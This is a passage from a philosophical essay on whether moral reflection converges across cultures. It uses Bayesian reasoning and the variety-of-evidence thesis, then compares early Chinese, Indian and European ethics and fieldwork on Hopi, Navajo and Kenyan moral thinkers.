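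Suppose we first assign these three hypotheses probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and then learn that a group of related thinkers came to agree on some moral question after reflecting. Either kind of convergence would make this agreement likely, so let its probability be 80% under each. Without convergence, related thinkers might still agree by luck or conformity, so let the probability be 20%.

We apply Bayes' theorem by multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, which gives 0.24, 0.32 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.62, gives new probabilities of about 39% for universal convergence, 52% for regional convergence and 10% for no convergence. The agreement makes universal convergence more likely than before, but only because it counts against the hypothesis of no convergence. The odds of universal against regional convergence are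 still 3 to 4.

More evidence from related thinkers can't change the odds between universal and regional convergence. If we found an unlimited number of these thinkers, and each counted as fresh evidence, the probability of no convergence would fall to almost zero, but universal convergence would rise only to 43% and regional convergence to 57%. Similarly, observing one culture in the toy models could not show whether other cultures had the same resting point.

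Now suppose we learn that an independent tradition reached the same conclusion. Say the probability of this is 0.6 if convergence is universal, since the tradition might not have reflected for long enough, 0.2 if convergence is regional, since two regions might happen to have similar endpoints, and 0.1 if there is no convergence. The probabilities of the three hypotheses become about 67%, 30% and 3%. Universal convergence is now more likely than regional convergence, a result that agreement among related thinkers could not have produced, however many of them agreed. If the independent tradition had disagreed, the probability of universal convergence would have fallen to 24%.

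| Evidence | Universal | Regional | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Related thinkers agree | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| Related thinkers agree, and so does an independent tradition | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| Related thinkers agree, but an independent tradition does not | 24% | 63% | 13% |

Someone who thinks conformity is very strong might choose other numbers and say that related thinkers would agree 60% of the time even without convergence. Their agreement would then reduce the probability of no convergence only from 30% to 24%, which is weak evidence that reflection unites anybody. Someone who starts out almost sure of universal convergence will still be almost sure after hearing from the related thinkers. The odds between universal and regional convergence change only if the evidence is more likely under one than under the other.

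Universal convergence might make agreement among related thinkers more likely than regional convergence does, if a pull that affects all human beings is stronger than one that depends on local habits. If the probabilities of agreement were 0.9 under universal convergence and 0.8 under regional convergence, the odds of universal against regional convergence would rise from 3:4 to about 3.4:4. But one could as easily argue the reverse, because under regional convergence both shared human psychology and shared local habits would bring neighbours together.

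The figures for the independent tradition are more doubtful. Agreement about theft would be weak evidence, since even the paperclip and staple societies would probably forbid stealing. If the probability of such agreement under regional convergence were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the odds of universal against regional convergence would rise only from 3:4 to 3.6:4. The most useful agreement would be on a question that the need to cooperate doesn't settle, such as whether the suffering of animals or distant strangers matters for its own sake.

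If the related thinkers had reflected and still disagreed, the same assumptions would give probabilities of about 16% for universal convergence, 21% for regional convergence and 63% for none. Sharing books and teachers makes agreement easier, so disagreement among these thinkers counts more heavily against convergence. Leiter was therefore right to think that long disputes among Western philosophers are important evidence, although the difficulty of the questions may explain some of them.

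### When variety helps and when it may not

The advantage of an independent tradition seems to be an instance of what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis. According to this thesis, other things being equal, evidence from several independent sources supports a hypothesis more than the same amount of evidence from one source. For example, most people would rather have two witnesses to a robbery than one witness who tells the story twice.

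But the thesis has exceptions. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that when sources may be unreliable, positive results from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from several independent instruments.

An example with invented numbers shows how. A box contains kits for detecting lead in water, and only 20% of them work. A working kit always gives the right result. A broken one shows "lead" at random 20% of the time, whatever is in the water. A certain well has a 50% chance of containing lead. If two different kits each show "lead", that probability rises to about 84%. If one kit shows "lead" twice, it rises to about 88%, because a broken kit would show "lead" twice only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is good evidence that the kit works. Switching to a second kit adds less support because the new kit has only a 20% chance of working.

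This exception depends on how the kits fail. Suppose instead that every broken kit is stuck, so that 20% of them always show "lead" and the rest never do. A second result from the same kit then adds nothing, and the probability stays at the 69% it reached after the first. Results from two different kits still raise it to 84%. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) argues against Bovens and Hartmann that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased rather than answering at random. But Claveau also found that once sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always mean more confirmation.

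If a philosophical tradition is unreliable, the likely cause is a shared bias rather than random error. Aristotle's readers, for example, may all have condemned lending at interest because the same education pushed them in that direction. When the concern is shared bias, evidence from a second tradition is usually more useful than evidence from another member of the first.

The comparison has limits. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) notes that an unreliable instrument gives totally irrelevant information in both earlier models, and offers a model in which reliability works differently. A biased philosopher may still notice real reasons, as Aristotle did when he saw that capture in war is a poor justification for enslaving someone. So when we rank traditions, we have to consider how well their members reasoned as well as how independent the traditions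 are.

Agreement among a long series of careful European philosophers could convince us that reflection leads Europeans to the same moral views. To conclude the same about other people, we would still need some reason to think they are similar to Europeans in the ways that affect where reflection leads. Similarly, repeated tests of one well may make us certain that the test kit works and that the well contains lead, but we still wouldn't know whether there is lead in the well in the next valley.

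### What would have to be the same elsewhere

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel examined this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Scientists often study one population, such as laboratory rats, to learn about another, such as humans. Steel argued that to extrapolate, they need evidence that the same mechanism works in both. A drug can reliably have an effect in rats that it doesn't have in people, so reliability in rats isn't enough.

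This creates a puzzle that Steel called the extrapolator's circle. If scientists have to study the mechanism in people before they can trust the results from rats, the rats seem unnecessary. Steel answered that scientists can concentrate on comparing the stages of the mechanism where the two populations are most likely to differ. One of his examples was aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on peanuts and grain, which causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. Scientists could not tell from those results alone which animal was the better guide to humans, so they compared how the species process the poison and found that people resemble rats more than mice in the relevant respects.

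To extrapolate from European philosophers to everyone, a reader similarly has to check the stages of reflection where people are likely to differ. People everywhere can probably notice when a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, so that stage may need little checking. They are more likely to differ over what counts as a good argument and over whether to give up the principle or the judgment, which even two sisters from the same home decided differently.

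The answer may also vary from one moral change to another. If Europeans gave up Aristotle's theory of natural slavery because they learned that no people lacks the ability to deliberate, the same discovery should undermine the theory anywhere. But if they gave it up because they believed that every human being bears the image of God, their argument would not persuade someone who had never believed in such a God. That person might still reject slavery for reasons no European had thought of, but we can't learn from the agreement of European philosophers whether anyone did.

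## Moral philosophy in early China and India

The oldest large bodies of moral argument that developed with little or no Greek influence come from China and India. Thinkers in both places asked what people owe to strangers, whether family comes first and when war is wrong. One independent witness can provide stronger evidence than many related ones, so it matters how independent these thinkers were.

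### How separate the traditions were

Confucius, Mozi, Mencius and Xunzi are about as independent of Plato and Aristotle as any authors we can still read. Confucius died in 479 BC, Mozi taught later in the fifth century, Mencius in the fourth and Xunzi in the third. Buddhism did not reach China until about the first century AD, and no earlier Chinese text shows clear signs of Greek or Indian ethics. But the four were not independent of one another. Mozi criticised the followers of Confucius, Mencius criticised Mozi, and Xunzi criticised both Mozi and Mencius, so in a comparison with Europe they are closer to one witness than to four.

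India is a less clear case. Greek and Sanskrit descend from one ancestral language, and their oldest poems share a phrase meaning "undying fame", so a few ideas about honour may be a common inheritance. By 500 BC the Persian Empire ruled both Greek cities on the Aegean and part of the Indus valley. Still, the Buddha and the earliest Upanishads (scriptures about the self and its liberation) probably predate Alexander the Great's invasion in 326 BC, and scholars have found no Greek source for their main doctrines. After Alexander, Greek kings ruled parts of the region for long periods, and ideas could travel in either direction. The Greek sceptic Pyrrho went to India with Alexander's army, and some scholars think he learned from Buddhists there.

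Agreement between later philosophers calls for more caution, because ideas had passed between cultures. Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century philosopher whose reading of Mencius became orthodox in China, had studied Buddhism as a young man. Jesuits published Confucius in Latin in 1687, and European philosophers read him. Contact can also affect which ancient thinkers become famous. Few people read Mozi for most of the last two thousand years, and he was revived in the nineteenth century partly because Chinese scholars thought he had anticipated Western science and Christianity. We may therefore hear more about him than about equally able Chinese thinkers who resemble no European.

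### Mozi's case for impartial care

Mozi may have been a carpenter, and his followers compared moral standards to a compass and set square, which help even an unskilled worker do better than he could by eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* explains why they thought custom could not be such a standard. Defenders of expensive funerals pointed out that gentlemen everywhere kept holding them. Mozi answered with a story about a distant country whose people ate their first-born sons and abandoned their widowed grandmothers, and kept up these customs just as faithfully. He concluded that long use doesn't make a custom right, and that people need a better standard. Herodotus told similar stories in Greece at about the same time, but he took them to show that custom is king.

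Mozi's standard was the benefit of everyone, by which he meant wealth, a large population and social order. He blamed war, robbery and cruelty on people who disregard anyone outside their own family or state. His remedy was *jian ai*, translated as "universal love", "impartial caring" or "inclusive care", which meant that people should be as concerned for others, and for others' families and states, as for themselves and their own.

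Mozi's best-known argument, in the Chinese Text Project's *Universal Love III*, answers the objection that impartial care is admirable but useless. He describes two men. One says he cannot look after a friend as he looks after himself, so he lets his friend go hungry and leaves him unburied when he dies. The other feeds his friend, nurses him when he is ill and treats his friend's parents as his own. Mozi then asks which of them you would trust with your family if you were putting on armour for a battle you might not survive, or leaving on a mission to a distant state. He says that even people who reject impartial care would not be foolish enough to choose the first man, so their choice contradicts their own view.

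The choice is unfair because it leaves out a friend who would feed your children whenever he could but feed his own first. You might well prefer him to a man who cared equally about every child in the city. A friend who put your children before everyone else's might appeal to you even more. The argument also moves too quickly from what we want other people to do to what we should do ourselves. A thief prefers honest neighbours, but that doesn't give him a reason to be honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the Mohists missed this problem because they assumed that everyone was choosing a way of life for the whole society. Anyone who shares that assumption will find the argument much stronger.

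Mozi then asks people to choose between two rulers during an epidemic, one who thinks life is too short to worry about his subjects and one who puts them before himself. This version is more convincing, since even people who favour their own relatives usually want officials to be impartial. Mozi also answers the objection that impartial care neglects one's parents. He replies that a good son wants other people to treat his parents well, and that the best way to achieve this is to treat theirs well first. But this is a reason to help only parents whose children might return the favour.

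Mozi answers people who think impartial care is too difficult by pointing out that when Lord Ling of Jing admired slender waists, his subjects ate one meal a day until they could not stand without support. If a ruler could get people to do that, Mozi argues, rewards and punishments could make them care for one another within a generation. He may be right, but such agreement would come from obedience rather than reflection.

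### Mencius, Xunzi and Confucius

Mencius said that impartial care amounts to having no father. He made a better case against it in an exchange with a Mohist called Yi Zhi, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius*. He asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that people love a neighbour's baby as they love their own nephew. Both men accepted the moral authority of Heaven, and Mencius thought Heaven had made people naturally love their relatives more, so in his view the Mohists were asking people to act against Heaven. He also compared Yi Zhi's words with his choices, as Mozi had done with his own opponents. Mohists favoured cheap funerals, but in a passage quoted by *Episode 28 of This Is the Way*, a podcast about Chinese philosophy, Mencius observes that Yi Zhi had given his own parents a lavish one.

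Yi Zhi answered that care has no degrees but in practice begins with those who are close. Later Mohists also held that people should care equally about everyone but do more for their relatives. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English utilitarian, similarly defended special duties to relatives on the ground that fulfilling them usually does the most good. Mencius wanted people to extend the love they feel for their own parents and children to other people's. He and the Mohists could therefore agree that a man should feed his own mother first and not let his neighbour's mother starve. They would still disagree about why, and about what to do when favouring a relative would leave people in general worse off.

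Mencius also opposed Yang Zhu, who seems to have thought that people naturally look after themselves. Mencius asked his readers to imagine suddenly seeing a child about to fall into a well. Anyone would feel alarm and compassion, he said, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents or win praise, or disliked the child's cries. Allinson (1992) suggests that the example does less to prove human goodness than to mirror and activate it. Even if Mencius is right about the feeling, it may last only a moment, and he doesn't claim that everyone would act on it. People from many cultures probably share this starting point, but reflection could still lead them to different moral views.

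Mencius called such feelings "sprouts" and thought that people had to extend them. When a king spared a frightened ox on its way to slaughter, Mencius reminded him that his subjects were suffering too. When an official wanted to wait a year before abolishing an unjust tax, Mencius compared him to a man who steals a chicken every day and offers to cut down to one a month. Both arguments rely on the principle that people should treat similar cases alike, so this part of reflection is not unique to Europeans. But Mencius did not apply this principle as far as Peter Singer would. The king had ordered his servants to kill a sheep in place of the ox, and Mencius approved because the king had seen the ox and not the sheep, adding that gentlemen keep away from kitchens.

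Xunzi thought that Mencius was wrong about human nature. He argued that people are born wanting profit and comfort, and would fight if they followed their desires. They need teachers and ritual to make them good, as crooked wood needs steaming and pressing to make it straight. He also argued that people would not have needed sage kings if they were already good. Yet Xunzi believed that anybody in the street could become a sage, and he and Mencius recommended much the same life of study, ceremony and respect for parents. Their dispute may be partly verbal. Mencius used "nature" to mean what a thing develops into in healthy surroundings, while Xunzi used it to mean what a thing has without learning or effort, so compassion could be natural in Mencius's sense but not in Xunzi's.

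When a student asked Confucius for a single word to live by, he suggested "reciprocity", and explained that people should not impose on others what they do not want themselves. In *Practical Philosophy West and East*, Forster (2022) compares this with the Golden Rule of the New Testament and Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a principle. He argues that China developed "almost exactly the same set of first-order principles" as the West, and did so earlier. Besides the Golden Rule, these principles include decent treatment for all human beings and a low opinion of fame, power, violence, revenge, wealth and lying.

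The same rule can lead to different conduct, however. In the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic, Confucius says he should serve his father as he would expect a son to serve him. A man who follows this advice will probably obey his father. Someone who thinks that adults are equals could follow the Golden Rule and conclude that neither a father nor his grown son should obey the other, because they have a different view of what a father may reasonably want.

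In a footnote, Forster mentions Confucius's low opinion of women and Aristotle's views on slaves, and warns against letting a few ugly views hide an attractive whole. But someone who chooses the attractive principles first and treats the rest as exceptions will find agreement between almost any two traditions. Forster also lists Mozi among those who disregarded wealth and did not seek power, a description that fits him only loosely. Mozi counted wealth as a basic good for society, and his movement found government posts for its members.

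### Ashoka's remorse and Shantideva's argument

The emperor Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the mid-third century BC. In an inscription called the Thirteenth Rock Edict, he says that he deported 150,000 people and killed 100,000 in conquering Kalinga, on the east coast, and that many more died. He says he feels remorse and would now grieve if even a hundredth or a thousandth as many suffered the same fate. He hopes his descendants will not seek new conquests. In other edicts he restricts the killing of animals and describes providing medical care for people and animals.

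Few rulers have publicly regretted a victory, and Ashoka's concern for people he had already defeated is hard to explain by a need to cooperate with them. His case is weaker evidence about the effects of reflection. He did not free Kalinga, he warned the forest peoples in the same edict that he still had the power to punish them, and the copies of his edicts in Kalinga leave out his statement of regret. He was also a Buddhist, so he may have learned his concern for all creatures from his teachers.

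Mozi had already argued that conquest was wrong. He observed that people blame a man who steals peaches, and blame him more if he steals an ox or commits murder, yet gentlemen praise a ruler who invades a whole state. He compared them to someone who calls a little black "black" and a lot of black "white". Aristotle thought it just to make war on people who, in his view, were born to be ruled but refused to submit. Most readers today are closer to Mozi and Ashoka on this question than to Aristotle.

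Shantideva, an Indian Buddhist monk who probably lived in the eighth century, tried to show that suffering matters whoever has it. His argument, in the eighth chapter of the *Bodhicaryavatara*, a guide for people who want to free all beings from suffering, runs roughly as follows:

1. I may think I should prevent only my own suffering, because other people's does not hurt me.
2. But my future suffering does not hurt me now, and I still try to prevent it.
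3. I may reply that the person who suffers later will be me. But a person is only a series of connected physical and mental events. "Person" is a convenient word for the series, as "army" is for many soldiers.
4. I may reply that whoever has a pain should deal with it. But a hand protects a foot, although the pain in the foot is not the hand's.
5. So no suffering has an owner in a sense that could make it more important than any other suffering. I should prevent all of it or none.
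6. Everyone agrees that suffering is worth preventing. Therefore I should prevent all of it.

Paul Williams objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that pain makes no sense without somebody who feels it, so Shantideva's denial that persons exist leaves nobody to help. A defender can answer that Shantideva denies only a lasting self behind the series of events, and that such a series can include pain. The last two steps seem more vulnerable. An egoist who accepted the earlier ones could stop worrying about his own future rather than start worrying about everyone else's. Shantideva relies on a shared conviction that suffering is bad, which Parfit tried hard to reconcile with Nietzsche's views.

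Parfit came to a similar view of persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), mainly by thinking about imaginary cases such as teleportation and divided brains. He reported that it made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. He was more cautious than Shantideva, since he thought that someone who accepted the view could defensibly keep or give up special concern for their own future. He quoted Buddhist texts in an appendix and wrote that the Buddha would have agreed with him.

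Parfit does not seem to have taken his view from Buddhism. But he drew on a European debate that goes back to Locke and Hume, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that Hume could have heard about Buddhist ideas from Jesuits in France. If the two lines of thought were independent, they are an impressive example of agreement on a question that the need to cooperate does not settle. But most people in either tradition did not accept the view. Philosophers of the Hindu Nyaya school argued against the Buddhists for centuries that there is a lasting self, and Parfit has had critics too.

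### A stolen sheep and a dead labourer

The governor of She told Confucius about a man so upright that he had testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that upright people in his village behaved differently, with fathers covering up for their sons and sons for their fathers. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a labourer who had killed a slave. The father had tied the labourer up and left him in a ditch, where he died. Socrates says that most people would not know how such a prosecution could be right, and that only someone far advanced in wisdom would attempt it. In *What if the Father Commits a Crime?*, Zhu (2002) notes that Socrates and Confucius apparently respond in the same way.

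But Socrates never tells Euthyphro to drop the case. He asks what piety is and shows that Euthyphro cannot say. In *A Critical Appreciation of Socratic Philosophical Thought in the Narrative of Euthyphro*, Chen and Du (2024) find that Socrates neither simply supports the prosecution nor simply opposes it. Liu argues in *Emotionales versus Rationales* that Socrates and Confucius differ more deeply, because Socrates based virtue on rational knowledge while Confucius based it on love between relatives.

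Confucius may not have made the remark. Weingarten (2014), in *Delinquent Fathers and Philology*, argues that it probably derives from a story in the *Lüshi chunqiu*, a compilation of the third century BC, or from a closely related version, and warns against reading too much into so few words. In the *Lüshi chunqiu*, the son reports his father, offers to die in his place, and then escapes execution by pointing out how honest and devoted he has been. Confucius complains that the son has used one father to win a reputation twice. This criticizes the son's vanity but leaves open whether a more modest son should have reported his father.

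The crimes also differ, since a man's death is more serious than the loss of a sheep. Mencius discussed a case closer to Euthyphro's when a student asked him what the sage king Shun would have done if his father had killed someone. Mencius answered that Shun would not have stopped the judge from arresting his father, but would have given up the throne, carried his father away in secret and lived happily with him by the sea. So Mencius would probably not have sided with Euthyphro, even about a killing.

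Euthyphro's relatives didn't side with him either, and told him it was impious for a son to prosecute his father. He replied that it was ridiculous to care whether the dead man was a stranger or a relative, and the governor of She might have agreed. In both societies, some people put loyalty to a father first and others put impartial justice first. Choosing Confucius to represent China and Euthyphro to represent Greece would make the cultures look more different than they were.

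Chinese philosophers still disagree about whether a son should report his father for stealing a sheep. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, describes a long debate that Liu began by calling the Confucian attitude a source of corruption. Defenders replied that society depends on harmonious families, that love for relatives is the root from which concern for others grows, and that a moral rule should not demand what most sons cannot do. Critics answered that hiding crimes encourages more of them, that a diseased root needs treatment, and that a son who did what most sons cannot would deserve extra praise.

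Huang thinks both sides have overlooked what Confucius meant by uprightness, which includes making other people upright. On his reading, the son should urge his father to put things right rather than expose him, because a father is more likely to listen to a son who has stayed loyal. This would satisfy some of the demands of both family and justice, but it does not settle what the son should do if his father refuses to listen and steals another sheep. Huang also notes that most of the people who started the debate trained in Western philosophy, so their criticisms cannot show what Confucians would have concluded without European influence.

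### Was Mozi a utilitarian?

Mozi's moral views differ from Bentham's in important ways, though English-speaking readers sometimes call Mozi a utilitarian, which makes him look like an early and independent witness for Bentham. Bentham wanted to promote happiness, which individuals feel, while Mozi wanted to promote wealth, population and social order, which are largely features of a whole society. Mozi also counted the virtues of kind fathers and dutiful sons as part of social order, so he thought being a good son was valuable in itself. He assessed practices and ways of life more than single actions.

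These differences affected what Mozi recommended. He condemned the expensive concerts of his day because they used up resources that could have fed and clothed the poor. Bentham might have reached the same conclusion, but he would have had to count the audience's pleasure in the concerts' favour. Mozi also wanted everyone to adopt the moral judgments of their superiors, provided those superiors were virtuous, a view Mill would have rejected.

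Translators can create or remove a disagreement between philosophers. In W. P. Mei's translation of *Universal Love III*, Mozi attacks "partiality", which appears to condemn anyone who loves their own children more than other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates the same word, *bie*, as "exclusion", and explains that it means despising and hurting outsiders. Mozi condemns what Mencius defends if Mei is right, but if the encyclopedia is right, the two are closer than Mencius thought, because Mencius never recommended hurting outsiders.

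If European words distorted Chinese ethics too badly for us to compare it with European ethics, we could not say that the two disagree either. Slingerland, in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, argues that Aristotle and Confucius describe moral self-improvement in structurally similar ways, and that this gives us a basis for comparing them even though they differ about its content. We can also compare thinkers without those words, by asking what each would have told a ruler who wanted to invade a weaker neighbour or spend a year's taxes on a funeral, and why. Compared this way, Mozi and Bentham both judge customs by their effects on everybody, but they disagree about which effects matter.

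### Shared answers and shared disputes

Some of the same moral conclusions appear in China, India and Europe. Mozi, Mencius, Ashoka and the Greek Stoics all thought that strangers deserve some concern, and the *Analects*, the *Mahabharata* and the New Testament all contain versions of the Golden Rule. Much of this agreement could come from the need to cooperate. Shantideva's concern for every being that can suffer is better evidence that people from different cultures can reason their way to concern for those outside their own group.

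Other commitments have no close match in modern European ethics. Confucians made ritual propriety a central virtue, and it covered everything from greeting a guest to mourning a parent into the third year. Mencius allowed exceptions, since he thought a man should save his sister-in-law from drowning even though ritual forbade him to touch her. But few European philosophers have considered ritual as important as justice. Buddhists, Jains and many Hindus held that the highest goal was liberation from rebirth. Plato came close when he suggested that philosophers' souls might escape rebirth, but few later Europeans followed him.

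Better knowledge might remove the disagreement about liberation, because if people are not reborn, they have no cycle of rebirth to escape. The Cārvāka thinkers of India rejected liberation as a goal for this reason. The disagreement about ritual would be harder to remove this way. Xunzi did not think that spirits came to enjoy the sacrifices, but he still valued the ceremonies because they gave proper form to grief and respect. The disagreement about ritual is among the differences between early China and modern Europe that are most likely to be fundamental.

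There are also questions that divided thinkers within each tradition, but on which different sides prevailed:

| Question | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Is human nature good? | Mencius said yes and Xunzi no. Mencius's view became orthodox. | Rousseau said yes and Hobbes no. Most churches had long taught original sin. |
| May people put family before strangers? | Mencius said yes. Mozi asked for equal concern. Mencius's view became orthodox. | Euthyphro's relatives said yes and Euthyphro no. Kant and Bentham later built influential theories on impartiality. |
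| Can clear standards capture morality? | Mozi thought so. Most Confucians relied more on judgment and good examples. | Bentham thought so. Aristotle thought ethics could not be exact, but many later philosophers looked for a single principle. |

Success in these disputes depended on more than good arguments. For centuries, Chinese children learned to read from the *Three Character Classic*, which begins by declaring that human nature is good. Children in colonial New England learned the alphabet from a primer that began "In Adam's fall, we sinned all." Most readers of both books were taught an answer long before they were old enough to reflect on the question.

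Shared disputes show that people with no contact can notice the same considerations and find them difficult to balance. This counts against the idea that outsiders cannot understand a culture's moral thought, but it doesn't show that people from different cultures would resolve the disputes in the same way. People in every society sometimes have to choose between their parents and their neighbours, so they will ask who comes first whether or not there is an answer they would all accept on reflection. The different majority views in China and Europe are what we would expect if views converged only within regions, but they could also arise if universal convergence were slow, or if emperors and churches had backed different sides.

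Knowing which way people moved as they argued would tell us more. Yi Zhi and the later Mohists allowed people to do more for their relatives, while Mencius asked people to extend their family feeling to strangers. Sidgwick reached a similar compromise more than two thousand years later. This looks like a small example of convergence, but practical pressures may have pushed all of them in the same direction, since families are efficient at looking after their members. The Mohist movement faded after the state of Qin unified China in 221 BC, and the argument stopped before anyone could see whether the two sides would move any closer.

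## Moral thinkers in oral and Indigenous traditions

The best evidence on whether reflection leads everyone to the same moral views would come from people whose traditions owe nothing to Greece, the Bible, China or India. Most of those traditions were oral, so the most culturally distant thinkers left the fewest records. If someone in a fifteenth-century Hopi village thought hard about justice, we can't read what they concluded. We depend on outsiders who arrived later, asked questions and wrote down some of the answers.

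We also need to know what individuals thought after reflecting, but outsiders have more often described what a whole community does. The anthropologist Paul Radin tried to correct this in *Primitive Man as Philosopher* (1927). He had interviewed Ho-Chunk people in Nebraska, then known as the Winnebago, and insisted on publishing their statements word for word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Sage Philosophy*, Radin warned that researchers who blend several people's accounts into one hide how much they disagreed. A blended account can make two cultures look further apart than they are, because it leaves out anyone who questioned local custom and might have agreed with people in the other culture.

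### Two philosophers among the Hopi and the Navajo

The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to know whether people from different cultures would still disagree about morality if they agreed about the facts. He couldn't learn this from most ethnographies, because they described customs without explaining the factual beliefs behind them. So he went to live among the Hopi of Arizona and questioned them about what they approved of and why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes. Some of them remarked on his "hard questions". He published the results as *Hopi Ethics* in 1954.

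In his best-known example, Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* explains that Brandt then looked for a factual belief to explain this. His informants did not think that animals feel no pain, or that a bird that died this way would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude" towards animal suffering.

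Michele Moody-Adams disputed this in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). She relied on the Gestalt psychology idea of situational meaning, which holds that what people are doing depends partly on what their culture takes them to be doing. The psychologist Karl Duncker had applied this idea to lending at interest. Medieval borrowers were often poor people in need, while many later borrowers wanted to expand a business. A theologian who condemned interest and a banker who defended it may therefore have been judging different acts. Similarly, Brandt and a Hopi father could judge different acts while watching the same child with a bird. Moody-Adams thought this problem was "insuperable" for anyone who claims that cultures have moral disagreements they could never resolve.

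This objection goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we can learn a lot about what people mean from careful observation and interviews, and that if we can't, realists have no evidence from other cultures either. Brandt had also done some of what the objection demands by asking his informants what they believed about the birds.

Still, Moody-Adams was right that Brandt had not established a fundamental disagreement. His informant reported what adults put up with in children, which doesn't show how those adults would have answered someone who objected. They may have believed that birds feel pain without often picturing it. Many white Americans in 1954 enjoyed rodeos or shot birds for sport, so the two groups may have cared about animals to a similar degree but learned to overlook different kinds of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion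 of radical disagreement, some realists also count a failure to reflect systematically as a shortcoming, like ignorance or bias. Brandt himself suggested in *Hopi Ethics* that calling an act wrong means roughly that one would feel obligated not to do it if one were normal, impartial and fully informed. He learned a good deal about what his informants believed, but much less about what they would feel under those conditions.

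John Ladd, another American philosopher, studied the Navajo of New Mexico in the early 1950s. He relied mainly on one respected elder, Bidaga, and spoke to him through an interpreter. Bidaga disapproved of stealing, lying and fighting, and thought people should help those in need. When Ladd asked why, Bidaga usually mentioned what would happen to the person who acted: a thief makes enemies, and someone who refuses to help others can't expect their help later. Ladd concluded that Navajo ethics was a prudent egoism that recommended generous behaviour.

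A researcher who asked only about rules would find that Bidaga and Kant agreed about lying. But Kant thought lying was wrong even when it benefited the liar, so they might disagree about a lie that nobody would discover. Asking about reasons can mislead too. Parents in many countries tell their children that nobody likes a liar, although they also think lying is wrong for other reasons. If Bidaga was giving the reasons he would have used to persuade a young man, then Ladd may have mistaken a way of teaching for a theory of ethics, and made the Navajo seem more different from other people than they were.

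Ladd printed his complete field notes in an appendix to *The Structure of a Moral Code* (1957), so readers can at least check his interpretation against Bidaga's translated words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* describe Ladd as somewhat more hopeful than Brandt about the problems that moral disagreement creates. But Bidaga was only one elder, so his views can't settle the question, and Ladd's notes don't show whether other thoughtful Navajo would have given the same reasons.

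### Kenyan sages who criticised custom

The Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka began a project at the University of Nairobi in the mid-1970s. He wanted to refute the beliefs that Africans without writing had no philosophy and that everyone in a traditional community thought alike. He and his colleagues looked for people whose neighbours came to them for advice. They asked these "sages" about God, death, freedom and ethics, challenged some of their answers, and published the interviews under the sages' names.

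*Sage Philosophy* (Oruka, 1990) presents seven "folk sages" and five "philosophic sages". Folk sages know their community's beliefs and can explain them well, but don't examine them critically. Philosophic sages do, and accept or reject those beliefs "on the authority of reason", as Oruka puts it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *African Sage Philosophy*).

Paul Mbuya Akoko, a philosophic sage from the Luo people, explained in an interview that a Luo man with many cattle placed some of them with poorer neighbours, who looked after them and drank the milk, but he never gave them away completely. A European landowner would have recognised much of this arrangement. Outsiders and African politicians often said that traditional Africans held property in common, and Akoko's account shows how an interview can correct a false belief about how cultures differ.

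Some of the sages reached conclusions that many readers elsewhere share. Abel M'Nkabui said that all human beings are equal and that inequalities are accidents of history, and he criticised his fellow Meru for their prejudice against blacksmiths. Zacharia Nyandere thought men and women were equal, although he knew that most Luo did not. Peris Njuhi Muthoni was glad that female circumcision was dying out, because the practice caused medical problems. Oruka classed all three as folk sages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each of his seven folk sages rejected the community's view on at least one topic, so the line between passing on custom and criticising it was less clear than Oruka thought.

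These examples offer some support for universal convergence, but Oruka's way of choosing sages made agreement with modern readers more likely. He preferred sages who gave reasons that did not depend on tradition or religious authority, the kind of reasoning that philosophy departments reward. He also looked for people who hadn't studied European philosophy, but by the 1970s Kenya had had decades of mission schools, colonial courts and newspapers. A Luo elder who believed in the equality of the sexes may have reached that view independently or heard it on the radio.

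Many of the other sages told Oruka that women were inferior to men, and he and his students interviewed few women. He warned readers that these sages were reflecting the prejudices of their time, and noted that famous European philosophers had done the same. Even if so, the sages who favoured equality may also have been influenced by their time, so we can't discount only the answers we dislike.

The interviewers' questions could also distort the answers. The philosopher Bruce Janz objects that questions like "What is wisdom?" steered the sages towards the kind of definition Socrates wanted. A sage who went along with this would sound more like a Greek philosopher than usual. Omedi Ochieng worries that the interviews could instead make sages seem to have no reasons for their beliefs. Some may not have realised that an interviewer who challenged them wanted a defence, or may not have valued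 that kind of argument, although they might have given good reasons to a neighbour who came for advice.

Even Oruka described Kenyan thought differently to different audiences. In a court case over where to bury the Luo lawyer S. M. Otieno, Oruka testified as an expert on Luo customs. The widow's lawyer asked whether some people in traditional society had wanted to depart from custom. Oruka, who had spent over a decade looking for such people, answered that "in a traditional communal society there were very few rebels".

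### Yoruba healers and the translation of "know"

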